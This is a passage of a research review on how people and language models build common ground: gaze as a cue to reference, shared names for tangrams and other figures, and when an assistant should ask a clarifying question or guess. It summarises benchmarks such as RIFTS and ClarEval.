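*VL4Gaze* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used more varied photographs. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct gaze direction from eight options 57.5% of the time, Claude 4 Opus 48.8% and GPT-5 43.6%. A small Qwen model reached 85.2% after training on the dataset.

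The gap was much smaller when models described the object the person was looking at. A judge model scored GPT-5 at 0.644 and the trained model at 0.696. GPT-5 may have narrowed the gap by guessing from the scene, since a man sitting at a laptop is probably looking at its screen. The scores may also favour the trained model, because the judge came from the same Qwen family and had written the reference descriptions.

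Better gaze reading would reduce users' privacy. Zhang and colleagues warn that people may not want a machine to interpret their gaze without explicit consent, for example while they type a password. Wilson and colleagues note that eye movements can reveal personal information and preferences, so any assistant that uses eye-movement data must keep it secure.

### Whether gaze shows understanding

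People also look at each other to check that they have been understood, so gaze might help an assistant detect a failed reference. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Gaze as Evidence for Common Grounding*, looked for this in 46 MapTask dialogues, in which one person guides another whose map has different landmarks along a route. They used existing labels that record which landmark each person took a phrase to mean. Both people had the same landmark in mind for 3,807 of the 5,144 references, while 1,261 were still pending and only 76 were misunderstood.

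Li and colleagues compared the 3,807 aligned references with all the others. During aligned references, speakers spent about 3 percentage points more of their time looking at the map and 3 points less looking at their partner. They also shifted their gaze slightly less. But the 46 dialogues involved only 24 people, in six groups that shared participants. When Li and colleagues accounted for this, none of the differences remained statistically significant.

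Gaze slightly improved predictions of whether a reference was aligned. Adding the best set of gaze measures to basic information about the speaker's role and whether the two participants could see each other raised the score from 0.47 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect. The size of the gain depended on how Li and colleagues divided the data for testing.

Associations were stronger in a second collection, in which one person taught another a board game. Explainers looked at the table about 10 percentage points more when the explainer or learner judged that the learner had understood, and this difference remained in the stricter analysis.

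These results give little support for using gaze alone to detect misunderstandings. The MapTask comparison includes only 76 misunderstood references, so it mostly separates aligned references from pending ones. The gaze labels also record only whether someone looked at the map, at their partner or away, so they cannot show whether both people looked at the same landmark.

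## Whether models build shared names with a partner

People who keep referring to the same thing usually settle on a short name for it. After an hour's work, a programmer and a colleague may both call the daylight-saving error in `shift_zone` "the clock bug", although nobody else would know what they meant. If an assistant could do the same, the user wouldn't have to describe the error each time.

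Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied how such names develop. They seated eight pairs of students with a screen between partners. Both partners had the same 12 tangrams, which are abstract figures made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, described the figures one at a time in a fixed order. The other, the matcher, tried to arrange their own copies in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked, and each pair did the task six times, with the figures in a new order each time.

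On the first trial, one director said that a figure "looks like a person who's ice skating", but with two arms out in front. By the fourth trial, the description had become "the ice skater". Other descriptions shortened similarly.

| Average over all pairs | First trial | Sixth trial |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | About 1 |
| Figures that needed only a description and an "okay" | 18% | 84% |
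| Figures for which the matcher asked for more description | 36% | 3% |

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs had evidence that the pairs were relying on earlier agreements, though they may also have become better at describing tangrams. On the first trial, descriptions became about 4.6 words shorter with each position, because fewer figures remained to confuse with the right one. On the sixth, they shortened by only 0.4 words per position, which suggests that the director was using an agreed name regardless of how many figures remained. However, descriptions that were already short had less room to shrink. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment by Krauss and Weinheimer in the 1960s, in which speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back.

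### Why a name belongs to a pair

Brennan and Clark later called these agreements conceptual pacts, in which partners temporarily agree to see a thing in a particular way. Two people who say "the ice skater" have agreed to see a skater in the figure, where another pair might see a dancer. A pact differs from the ordinary meaning of a word, which a whole community knows. Brennan and Clark found that partners within a conversation tended to agree on a term for an everyday object, but people in different conversations chose the same term only about 10% of the time.

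A new partner was not part of the agreement, so the speaker cannot count on them to understand the name. Listeners also seem to remember who agreed to what. In *When conceptual pacts are broken*, listeners took longer to find an object when their original partner replaced an agreed name with a new one, but the same new name did not slow them down in this way when a new partner used it.

This matters for reference resolution because a change of name can indicate that the speaker means something else. If a programmer has said "the clock bug" all morning and then writes "the timezone error", they may mean a different error. The same phrase from a colleague who has just joined the chat is much weaker evidence of that.

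### Understanding another pair's names

A model might understand a name that two people have agreed on but be unable to develop one itself. Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) tested understanding separately in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* by giving four open models transcripts of ten tangram games between people. The models had to work out which of 12 figures each description meant, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

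| Earlier turns the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | Slightly above chance |
| From other groups' games | 30–50% |
| From the same game | Rose to about 80% |

Accuracy was also low when the history came from the same game but left out every turn about the figure in question. Knowing that a group called one figure "the ice skater" apparently helped little with the group's names for the other figures. Without the right history, later descriptions were generally harder than early ones, as one would expect if the players' names had become more private.

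The models had an advantage over the people who read the same transcripts. The models received the correct answer for every earlier turn, while the people learned only whether their own choice was right. A model could find an earlier description with similar wording and copy its answer. People did much better than the models at the start, when there was no history to use. One model, Qwen 2.5 VL, got worse in later rounds, perhaps because the transcript had become too long for it.

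### Solving puzzles with a person

Reading someone else's conversation is easier in one respect than taking part, because the reader does not have to help fix misunderstandings. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 40 people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1 by text chat. In each pair, the helper saw a target pattern of four pieces, while the worker had 24 pieces, many of them similar, but could not see the target. The person was the helper in half of the pairs and the worker in the rest.

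Each pair did a practice puzzle and then four more, which used the same pieces in different patterns, so a good name for a piece would have been useful several times. In half of the pairs, the helper also received a picture of the worker's board whenever the worker sent a message. There were ten people in each combination of role and view.

Pairs with the shared view completed significantly more puzzles correctly. But accuracy did not improve significantly over the four puzzles, with or without the shared view, so the pairs showed little sign of benefiting from their experience together.

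In earlier studies, people who could not see their partner's work made up for it by asking more questions, confirming more often and describing things in more detail. But in pairs with GPT-4.1, human helpers and model workers made fewer clarifications and repairs when the helper could not see the board, and the total amount of text was about the same. Without the picture, a pair had less chance of noticing a mistake, and the model did little to find one. When one human worker asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it could not see the worker's progress and went on to the next piece instead of asking what was on the board.

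Even with the shared view, the model did not always carry a correction over to the next puzzle. In one puzzle, a human helper asked for the cream piece with horizontal lines, and the model placed it. The helper then had to tell the model to rotate it by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the helper asked for the same piece, and the model again placed it unrotated and needed the same correction. Leaving the piece unrotated may have been reasonable, since a new pattern could have needed a different orientation, but a partner who remembered the correction might have asked whether to rotate the piece again.

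People adapted their language to GPT-4.1 more than the model adapted to them. It kept using phrases such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", while a person might write "the checkerboard". The model also mentioned the ID numbers it needed to move pieces, and some people adopted these, as in "put ID0 on 0,0". The numbers were quick to type, but people had to remember them or look them up.

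Poelitz and colleagues tested only one model, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger ones, and only ten people per combination. They also didn't test human pairs using the same chat software, so the contrast with human behaviour relies on earlier experiments, in which people often spoke instead of typing.

### People, models and mixed pairs

Two other studies included human pairs. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) had partners match pictures of baskets over four rounds and tested GPT-5.2. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) used ten tangrams, each appearing five times, and tested GPT-5. Partners took turns as director in the tangram study but kept their roles in the basket study. The table shows how scores changed from the first round to the last.

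| Pair | Tangrams: accuracy | Tangrams: words per description | Baskets: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 80% to over 90% |
| Person and model | 54% to about 70% | About 30 at the end | No improvement with a human director; a steep fall with a model director |
| Two copies of the model | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | 92% to 77% |

The mixed pairs did poorly in both studies. Pairs of models nearly reached a perfect score with tangrams but got worse with baskets. One likely reason is that the models in the basket study received the text of earlier rounds without the pictures, so they could not check which basket an old description referred to. GPT-5.2 also sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds.

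Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, reran the basket task with pairs of models and included the earlier pictures. Accuracy was high this time, although they had also changed other parts of the set-up. They mainly wanted to know whether the models would shorten their descriptions. They compared a prompt with general advice to be informative but concise with one instructing the director to keep track of its descriptions and shorten them over the rounds.

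With the general advice, GPT-5.5 used an average of 710 words per round and GPT-5.2 used 1,251. With the explicit instruction to shorten, GPT-5.5 used 76% fewer words and GPT-5.2 used 63% fewer. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 described all 12 baskets in about 33 words, using names such as "tall cylinder", and 97.5% of the placements were correct. GPT-5.2 was right 92.5% of the time. The two prompts also differed in other ways, such as the output format, so the instruction to shorten may not explain the whole difference.

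Short descriptions are not enough for a person and a model to work well together. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to keep its descriptions short, shorten them further as the game went on, and compare the figures to familiar things. Messages in its games with people were then about as short as those between two people. Accuracy improved slightly but stayed well below that of human pairs, and the partners reused fewer of each other's words.

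Jones and colleagues suggest that people and models may interpret the figures differently. In the first experiment, 68% of descriptions in human pairs used a comparison, such as "the ice skater", but only 5% did in model pairs, which tended to describe the shapes. The new prompt raised the share of comparisons in mixed pairs to 53%, but most of the gap in accuracy remained. A model may make a comparison that its partner finds hard to see, which is less likely between two copies of the same model.

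### Would they have used the same words anyway?

Two speakers who describe the same figure will share some words even if they have never met. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tried to separate this overlap from the effect of a shared history. They compared 45 GPT-5 pairs with 42 human pairs from the KTH Tangrams corpus, a collection of spoken games. In each round, one partner described one of the 20 pieces on a board so that the other could find it.

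Wang and colleagues also made artificial pairs by matching rounds from different games in which someone described the same shape at a similar stage. Both speakers had experience of the shape, but they had not gained it together. If partners share words because of their shared history, real pairs should have more words in common than artificial ones.

| | Human pairs | GPT-5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds solved | 99.8% | 95.0% |
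| Words in the first description of a piece | 29.0 | 71.7 |
| Words in the second description | 15.3 | 69.1 |
| Turns with a shared expression, real pairs | About one in five | 97.9% |
| Turns with a shared expression, artificial pairs | Very few | 98.2% |

People shortened their descriptions by 47.3% the second time they referred to a piece, while GPT-5 shortened its own by 3.6%. Real human pairs also shared far more expressions than artificial ones, but GPT-5 showed no clear difference between real and artificial pairs.

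The evidence on length is more convincing than the evidence on shared expressions. GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, so almost every one contained something its partner also said. The artificial pairs already scored 98%, so the real pairs could hardly score higher. When Wang and colleagues measured how much shared material the partners used, they did find a modest difference between real and artificial GPT-5 pairs. But every GPT-5 player was a copy of the same model, so it would probably have chosen similar words with any partner.

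The GPT-5 games were also shorter, because they ended as soon as a player revealed a label it was supposed to keep secret. On average, a GPT-5 pair described each piece it encountered 1.7 times, compared with 3.9 for a human pair. Longer games might have given GPT-5 more chances to develop names, but people had already shortened their descriptions by nearly half at the second mention.

### Training a model to use shorter names

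Speaking takes people time and effort, while a model has no comparable reason to be brief unless its training or instructions supply one. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, added such a reason to the training of Gemma-3-12B. Their method used simulated games in which a speaker model described one of four pictures to a listener model:

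1. The speaker received the pictures, the target and the history of the game, and wrote four possible descriptions.
2. The listener guessed the target from each description.
3. A program chose the shortest description that led to a correct guess. It paired this one with every description that was longer or led to a wrong guess.
4. Training made the speaker more likely to produce the preferred description in each pair.

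If *c* is the target, *L*(*u*) is the listener's guess and |*u*| is the number of words in description *u*, the preferred description is

*u*\* = the shortest *u* for which *L*(*u*) = *c*

and the training favours *u*\* over any other *u* for which |*u*| > |*u*\*| or *L*(*u*) ≠ *c*.

For example, suppose the target shows a man flying a kite, and another picture also contains a man with a kite. The speaker might produce these descriptions:

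| Description | Words | Listener's guess |
|---|---|---|
| "man in a blue coat flying a kite on a beach" | 11 | Right |
| "man in blue coat" | 4 | Right |
| "man with a kite" | 4 | Wrong |
| "kite" | 1 | Wrong |

The training would favour "man in blue coat" over the other three. It never directly rewards a description for being shorter than the previous round's, but "blue coat" might fail at the start of a game and succeed once the listener has seen the longer version. The model can therefore learn that earlier rounds make shorter descriptions possible.

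The simulated training games used 500 sets of photographs, with 20 descriptions per game, and needed no conversations between people. For tangrams, the researchers first had to train the model's image processing on human-written descriptions, because the model could not describe the figures distinctly enough.

They then tested the trained speakers with human listeners, who chose a picture but could not reply. Over a game with photographs, the speakers' messages became 41% shorter and the listeners' success rose by about 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the fourth repetition, people also responded 52% faster with photographs and 35% faster with tangrams.

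Both parts of the preference were necessary. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% over a game. When the speaker was trained only to be brief, a simulated listener, GPT-5 mini, performed close to chance.

Other training methods also produce shorter descriptions. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) trained models on examples of people shortening their references. The models improved on new tasks but still formed shared names less readily than people. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trained speaker models with a simulated listener that estimated where a person would look while hearing a description. One version reduced the average description from 15.4 words to 4.0, and another raised human listeners' success by 4.8 percentage points. The shorter descriptions were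 more often ambiguous.

A model that uses short descriptions with everyone has not necessarily agreed on names with any particular partner. Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker adapted to the history of each game, but its human partner had no way to suggest a better name. In the original tangram experiment, the matcher could reject a description or add to it. An assistant would also need to adopt names from the user, who will often be the first to use a name like "the clock bug".

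### Imitation or agreement

An assistant that repeats "the clock bug" may only be copying a recent phrase, and so may a person. Some psychologists explain much of the repetition in human conversation by simpler processes such as priming, in which hearing a word makes a person more likely to use it. Repetition alone is therefore weak evidence of common ground, whether the speaker is a person or an assistant.

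If a name is part of common ground, the speaker uses it because the partner has accepted it. We would then expect the speaker to keep a name that worked and reconsider one that failed. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in human directors, and in GPT-5 when its partner was another copy of itself. But when GPT-5 described figures to a person, it reused about as much of a failed description as of a successful one. With the prompt to behave more like a person, it reused more after a success. Its sensitivity to the partner's response seems to depend on the partner and the instructions.

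In the basket study, GPT-5.2 repeated descriptions without reliably understanding them. As the matcher, it typically repeated the director's whole description after placing a basket, but it sometimes chose the wrong basket even after the partners seemed to have cleared up a confusion. The repetition was what Clark and Schaefer call a display, and the director could learn little from it about which basket the model thought was being described.

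The strongest evidence that the models do more than copy words is the rise from 56% to 99% in the tangram games between copies of GPT-5. Repeating words would not help unless the models also linked them to the right figures. But both players saw the correct figure after every guess, so they could have learned these links from the transcript without considering what the partner had accepted.

A model that fails to shorten its phrases may still have common ground with its partner. It may have the information it needs to use a short name but no incentive to use one. This would explain why models shorten their phrases when they are explicitly instructed to or when training penalizes length. But these results fit imitation equally well, since a model can also learn to shorten phrases without tracking what its partner knows.

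A change of partner would better distinguish tracking common ground from copying the transcript. Suppose a model and one person had settled on "the ice skater", and a newcomer then joined. A speaker who tracked common ground should return to a fuller description for the newcomer, while one who copied the transcript would probably continue with "the ice skater". *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* addresses a related question with artificial pairs, but it made them from finished games, so no model had to adjust to a new partner.

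An assistant could also keep an explicit record of agreements on names instead of inferring them from the transcript. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) proposes separate stores for agreements that are settled, under negotiation or ruled out. If the assistant suggested "the clock bug", the name would start under negotiation and become settled only if the user accepted it. The framework is not yet a complete interactive system, but it records whether the partner accepted a name, which counting repeated words cannot show.

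## When an assistant asks what is meant and when it guesses

An assistant that can't tell which of two things the user means can ask or go with the likelier one. If it asks "do you mean `shift_zone`, or the second error in `billing.py`?", a programmer has to notice and answer the question, but if it guesses wrong, they have to find and undo the mistaken edit. The better choice depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how serious a mistake would be.

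### Weighing a question against a mistake

Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, *L* the time the user loses if it is, and *q* the time a question takes. If the answer would settle the matter, the assistant should ask when

*p* × *L* > *q*

The table applies this to some invented cases.

| Situation | *p* | *L* | Expected loss from guessing | *q* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
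| Two plausible functions to edit | 20% | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute | Ask |
| One clear favourite | 5% | 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 1 minute | Guess |
| One clear favourite, but the request is to delete it and there is no backup | 5% | 10 hours | 30 minutes | 1 minute | Ask |
| Two plausible functions, and the user is at lunch | 20% | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 hour | Guess |

The break-even point is *p* = *q*/*L*. It is 10% for the ordinary edits and about 0.2% for the deletion.

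An assistant may also have to decide whether the user wants anything done at all. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a program from the late 1990s that estimated whether someone reading an email wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. If *G* means that the user wants the calendar, the expected utility of acting is

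EU(act) = P(*G*) · *u*(act, *G*) + [1 − P(*G*)] · *u*(act, not *G*)

Asking and doing nothing have formulas of the same form, and the program chooses the option with the highest value. Suppose the utilities are as follows:

| | User wants the calendar | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With these values, the program should do nothing if P(*G*) is below 33%, ask if it is between 33% and 75%, and act if it is above 75%. The thresholds depend on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone absorbed in another task, so the threshold for acting should then be higher. LookOut also let users set both thresholds.

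Paek and Horvitz (2000), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, applied the same reasoning to spoken conversation. Their system kept separate probabilities for whether the user was addressing it, whether it had heard the words correctly and whether it had understood the request, so it could ask about whichever was in doubt, as in "I'm not sure if I heard you correctly; did you want a shuttle?"

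The choice of question matters because the simple rule assumes that the answer will make clear what the user meant, and the answer to "Could you give me more details?" may not. In the first case in the table, a question that would prevent only 40% of wrong guesses saves an average of 48 seconds, which is less than the minute it takes.

The assistant can also reduce the time lost to a wrong guess. If it writes "I'll correct the daylight-saving error in `shift_zone`" before it starts, the programmer may catch a mistake after two minutes instead of ten. The expected loss then falls from two minutes to 24 seconds, and guessing becomes the better choice. Similarly, when LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week, following Horvitz's principle that when a system is uncertain, it should do less but do it correctly.

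All of this depends on the assistant's estimate of *p*. An assistant that estimates its chance of error at 2% when it is really 20% will guess too often even if it follows the rule.

### What people do

People seem to roughly follow the rule. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, had 125 participants imagine situations such as a customer asking a bartender "What drinks do you have?" The bartender could list everything, list one kind of drink, or ask what the customer wanted. Participants were more likely to ask when the menu was long and they knew nothing about the customer's taste. With a short menu, uncertainty made them more likely to list everything instead.

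Tsvilodub and colleagues modelled the choice between asking and guessing with expected regret, which is how much worse the best available response is, on average, than the response the speaker would give with full information. If a wrong guess loses *L* and a right guess loses nothing, expected regret is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of guessing wrong. In their model, the chance of asking rises smoothly with expected regret rather than jumping at a threshold.

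Their second experiment used instructions, some with an unclear referent. In one scenario, a friend in a kitchen says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and there are one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to respond in various ways. Across all the scenarios, some uncertainty raised the rating for a clarifying question by about 20 points, but more uncertainty did not raise it further.

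The seriousness of a mistake had a smaller effect. Ratings for asking were only about 4 points higher when a mistake was serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Uncertainty raised ratings by 21 points when mistakes were serious and 19 when they were minor, although the rule implies that seriousness should make a large difference. Its effect may have been weaker because participants were only imagining the situation.

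### How often models ask

Early chat models asked far fewer questions than people in the same position. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) used 300 written conversations in which one person taught, supported or tried to persuade another. For each message from the teacher, supporter or persuader, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write that message instead. They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and simple acknowledgements.

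GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these grounding acts. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 0.6%. People giving emotional support did so in 3.1%, and GPT-3.5 never did.

Shaikh and colleagues suspected preference training, in which developers train a model to produce the kind of reply that raters prefer. They trained Mistral 7B in two stages and tested it along the way. Training on example answers had no clear effect on whether the model used grounding acts at the same points as people, but agreement with people fell steadily during the preference training that followed. A possible reason is that in one widely used preference dataset, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

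The evidence that preference training made models ask at the wrong times is stronger than the evidence that it made them ask less, because its effect on the number of questions was less consistent. After preference training, Mistral asked fewer follow-up questions (16% of messages, down from 20%) but slightly more clarifying ones (0.9%, up from 0.5%). In a group of Llama models, grounding acts became 7% or 12% less common, depending on the training method.

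Telling GPT-3.5 to ask questions raised the share of its messages with a follow-up question from 11% to 42%, well above the human 28%. But it still did not ask clarifying questions at the same points as people did.

### Evidence from real conversations

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models, and in logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these with MultiWOZ, the booking conversations in which a person played the assistant. They used GPT-4o mini to label the grounding acts in each turn.

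| Share of turns | Language model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rewords a request | 5% | 4% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

According to the paper's summary, language models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification. The humans in this comparison were the models' users. People who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of turns, so the logs don't show that models clarify less than people doing the same job.

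Users asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the language models, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The models also gave far more than users had asked for, which can substitute for asking a question because a long answer may cover several readings of the request. However, the tasks differed. Booking a hotel room for a customer requires asking for dates, while explaining a historical event may not require any questions.

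The labels add some uncertainty. Three of the researchers checked them on 108 messages, but only seven of those contained a clarification. The researchers had also often disagreed at first about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up.

Corrections tended to come in clusters. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn dealt with a misunderstanding was 0.12 at the start of a conversation and 0.30 after another such turn. In Bing Chat, it rose from 0.08 to 0.32. One misunderstanding may lead to the next, or some requests may be difficult enough to need several corrections. If one misunderstanding does lead to the next, an early question is worth more than the rule above suggests, because *L* should include the later misunderstandings.

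### Newer models

Newer models ask more often, but the trend is uneven. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested three models on a puzzle like the one Poelitz and colleagues used, in which a helper tells a worker which pieces to place. The table shows how often each model answered an instruction with a clarifying question.

| Model | With images | With text only |
|---|---|---|
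| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% |

GPT-5 asked more often than its successor, and its questions were fairly well placed. With images, it asked in 22.3% of the cases where the original worker had chosen the wrong piece and 11.1% of the cases where the worker had chosen correctly. It still did not ask in more than three-quarters of the cases where a question would probably have helped.

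A model may fail to ask for clarification because it does not recognise the ambiguity, or because it recognises it and answers anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to separate the two using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the ten models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When just given the question to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

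This gap probably overstates how well the models recognised ambiguity. Most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct judgements reflect a general tendency to say "ambiguous". The models Su and Cardie tested were also fairly old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A reply that names all three actresses would count as an answer, although it may serve the user better than a question.

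### A test of when to ask

Shaikh and colleagues used their 2025 log study to build the RIFTS benchmark, which has 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. The model being tested writes one reply to each message, and the correct kind of reply depends on what the user was likely to do next.

| What the user was likely to do next | Example | Correct reply | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or reword something | "I need to remove a heart" | Clarifying question | 2.0% |
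| Clear up an uncertainty | "What causes tailbone pain?" | Clarifying question | 3.1% |
| Build on the answer | A request for a blog name of up to five characters | Follow-up question | 1.6% |
| None of these | A request to convert one type of Rust string to another | Neither | 96.1% |

The seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%. Choosing at random among the three kinds of reply would score 33%.

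The test set has 578 messages, and 139 of them need no clarifying question, so a model that never asked one would score 24%. The models' average of 23% therefore shows that they hardly ever asked, but it is weak evidence of whether they could tell when to ask.

Shaikh and colleagues raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B to 54% with a forecaster, a second model that predicts from the user's message what the user will do next. The software added an instruction to ask for clarification if the forecaster predicted trouble, or to ask a follow-up question if it predicted that the user would build on the answer. The 54% score is only slightly above the 50% that a model would get by asking a clarifying question every time, since 291 of the 578 messages call for clarification.

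The forecaster was also not very accurate. Its ROC AUC was 0.61, so it ranked a message that led to a given outcome above one that did not about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Predicting what users will do is difficult here because the forecaster is not given the assistant's reply.

The labels in RIFTS are better than this figure suggests, because RIFTS includes only messages on which the forecaster was confident and correct. But this selection favours the 54% result, since a forecaster trained in the same way should do unusually well on such messages. The labels also record what users did after a reply from a particular OpenAI model, which doesn't always show what a good assistant should have done. For example, someone who asks what causes tailbone pain may reasonably want a list of common causes first.

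Few of these messages involve an unclear referent. Most lack a goal, some background or a piece of code, so RIFTS is only indirect evidence about how a model would handle an unclear phrase like "the second one".

### Whether the answers help

An assistant that asks must also ask about the right thing and use the answer. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested this with 750 programming problems. It has three unclear versions of each, made by removing the goal, removing a requirement, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. For example, "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key" became "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'".

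The instructions told each agent to ask about anything unclear rather than guess, so the scores measure how well agents ask when prompted to, not how often they would ask by default. A simulated user looked for keywords in each question and gave a prepared answer. The table shows six of the eleven agents.

| Agent | Missing details recovered | Average turn in which it recovered them |
|---|---|---|
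| GPT5-Coder | 95.1% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.0% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 79.6% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.3% | 2.4 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 39.6% | 1.6 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 38.5% | 1.6 |

GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked about one detail, waited for an answer, and then asked about another. The last column counts only the details that an agent recovered, so Aider looks quick even though it missed most of the details. Aider is a code-editing program that runs on models from various companies. Its low score with GPT-5 suggests that the software around a model can matter as much as the model.

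Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o write code without asking clarifying questions. It solved 89.0% of the problems with full instructions and 8.9% with unclear ones, a gap they call catastrophic. No programmer could reliably guess what "process them" means when the goal is missing, so the gap shows that the removed information was necessary. The experiment didn't measure how often ordinary requests leave out so much.

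ClarEval also gives no credit for a sensible guess. When told to organise the list by "id", CodeLlama sorted it in ascending order without asking, which Li and colleagues counted as a failure. Most people would probably want ascending order, and reversing it takes a few seconds, so the ask-or-act rule would favour CodeLlama's choice.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured how much clearer instructions help agents on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. They rewrote the instructions to state what the grading script would check. In other runs, they kept the original wording and allowed up to five retries after a failure, with or without feedback from a simulated user about what had gone wrong. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed in all three of its runs.

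| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Retries without feedback | Retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with clear instructions worked slightly better than several attempts with unclear ones. Feedback after a failure helped all three models more than clarification beforehand, perhaps because some ambiguities appear only once the work has begun. However, the agents did not ask for any of this information, so the results suggest how much a good answer might help an agent that knew what to ask.

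### Training a model to ask

A clarifying question is at a disadvantage when raters judge one reply at a time. "Do you mean `shift_zone` or the error in `billing.py`?" contains no fix, so it may look worse than a confident edit to either. The question improves only the next reply, after the user has answered.

Several training methods therefore take later turns into account. CollabLLM (2025) simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible reply and rewards the reply for its effect on those turns. If the simulated programmer meant `billing.py`, an immediate edit to `shift_zone` leads to a complaint and a second attempt, while a question leads to the right edit. STaR-GATE (2024) trains models on questions that make a good final response more likely. ACT (2025) trains them on pairs of replies, one that asks a question and one that answers, using conversations where only some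 turns need a question.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, made the trade-off explicit in a game based on shopping conversations. A customer refers to an item, such as a jacket, and the model receives a list of the items the customer could mean. It can name one or ask about a property such as brand, price or position. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each of up to three questions costs 0.1. The average reward is

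(2 × accuracy − 1) − 0.1 × (average number of questions)

With two equally likely jackets, guessing earns an average of 0 points, and asking a question that distinguishes them earns 0.9. A wrong answer scores 2 points less than a right one, so a question that resolves the ambiguity is worth asking whenever the chance of guessing wrong is above 5%.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy calculated how many questions a well-informed player would need in each of the 2,483 test cases. The player would need none in 1,701 cases, one in 550 and more than one in 220. The remaining 12 had no solution.

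In a system called BACE, one model writes both a question and an answer at each turn, and a separate component chooses between them using a list of the items that are still possible. The rewards train only this component, so training can correct when the system asks without changing how it words its questions. BACE asked the right number of questions more consistently than two established reinforcement learning methods.

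The game leaves out the hardest part of the decision, which is listing the possible meanings. When the customer's meaning is clear, the model's list has only one item, so the model can decide whether to ask by counting. In the programmer's case, the assistant has to make the list itself. If it never considers `billing.py`, the request will seem clear, and it will go ahead without asking even if its rule for when to ask is perfect. In the game, the customer also always answers correctly, and every question carries the same penalty.

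### Asking too much

Clarifying questions have drawbacks that a benchmark may not measure. They interrupt the user, and Shaikh and colleagues note in both studies that such questions can lead people to disclose private information the task does not require. When an assistant asks about every small doubt, the user also no longer saves effort by making a short request.

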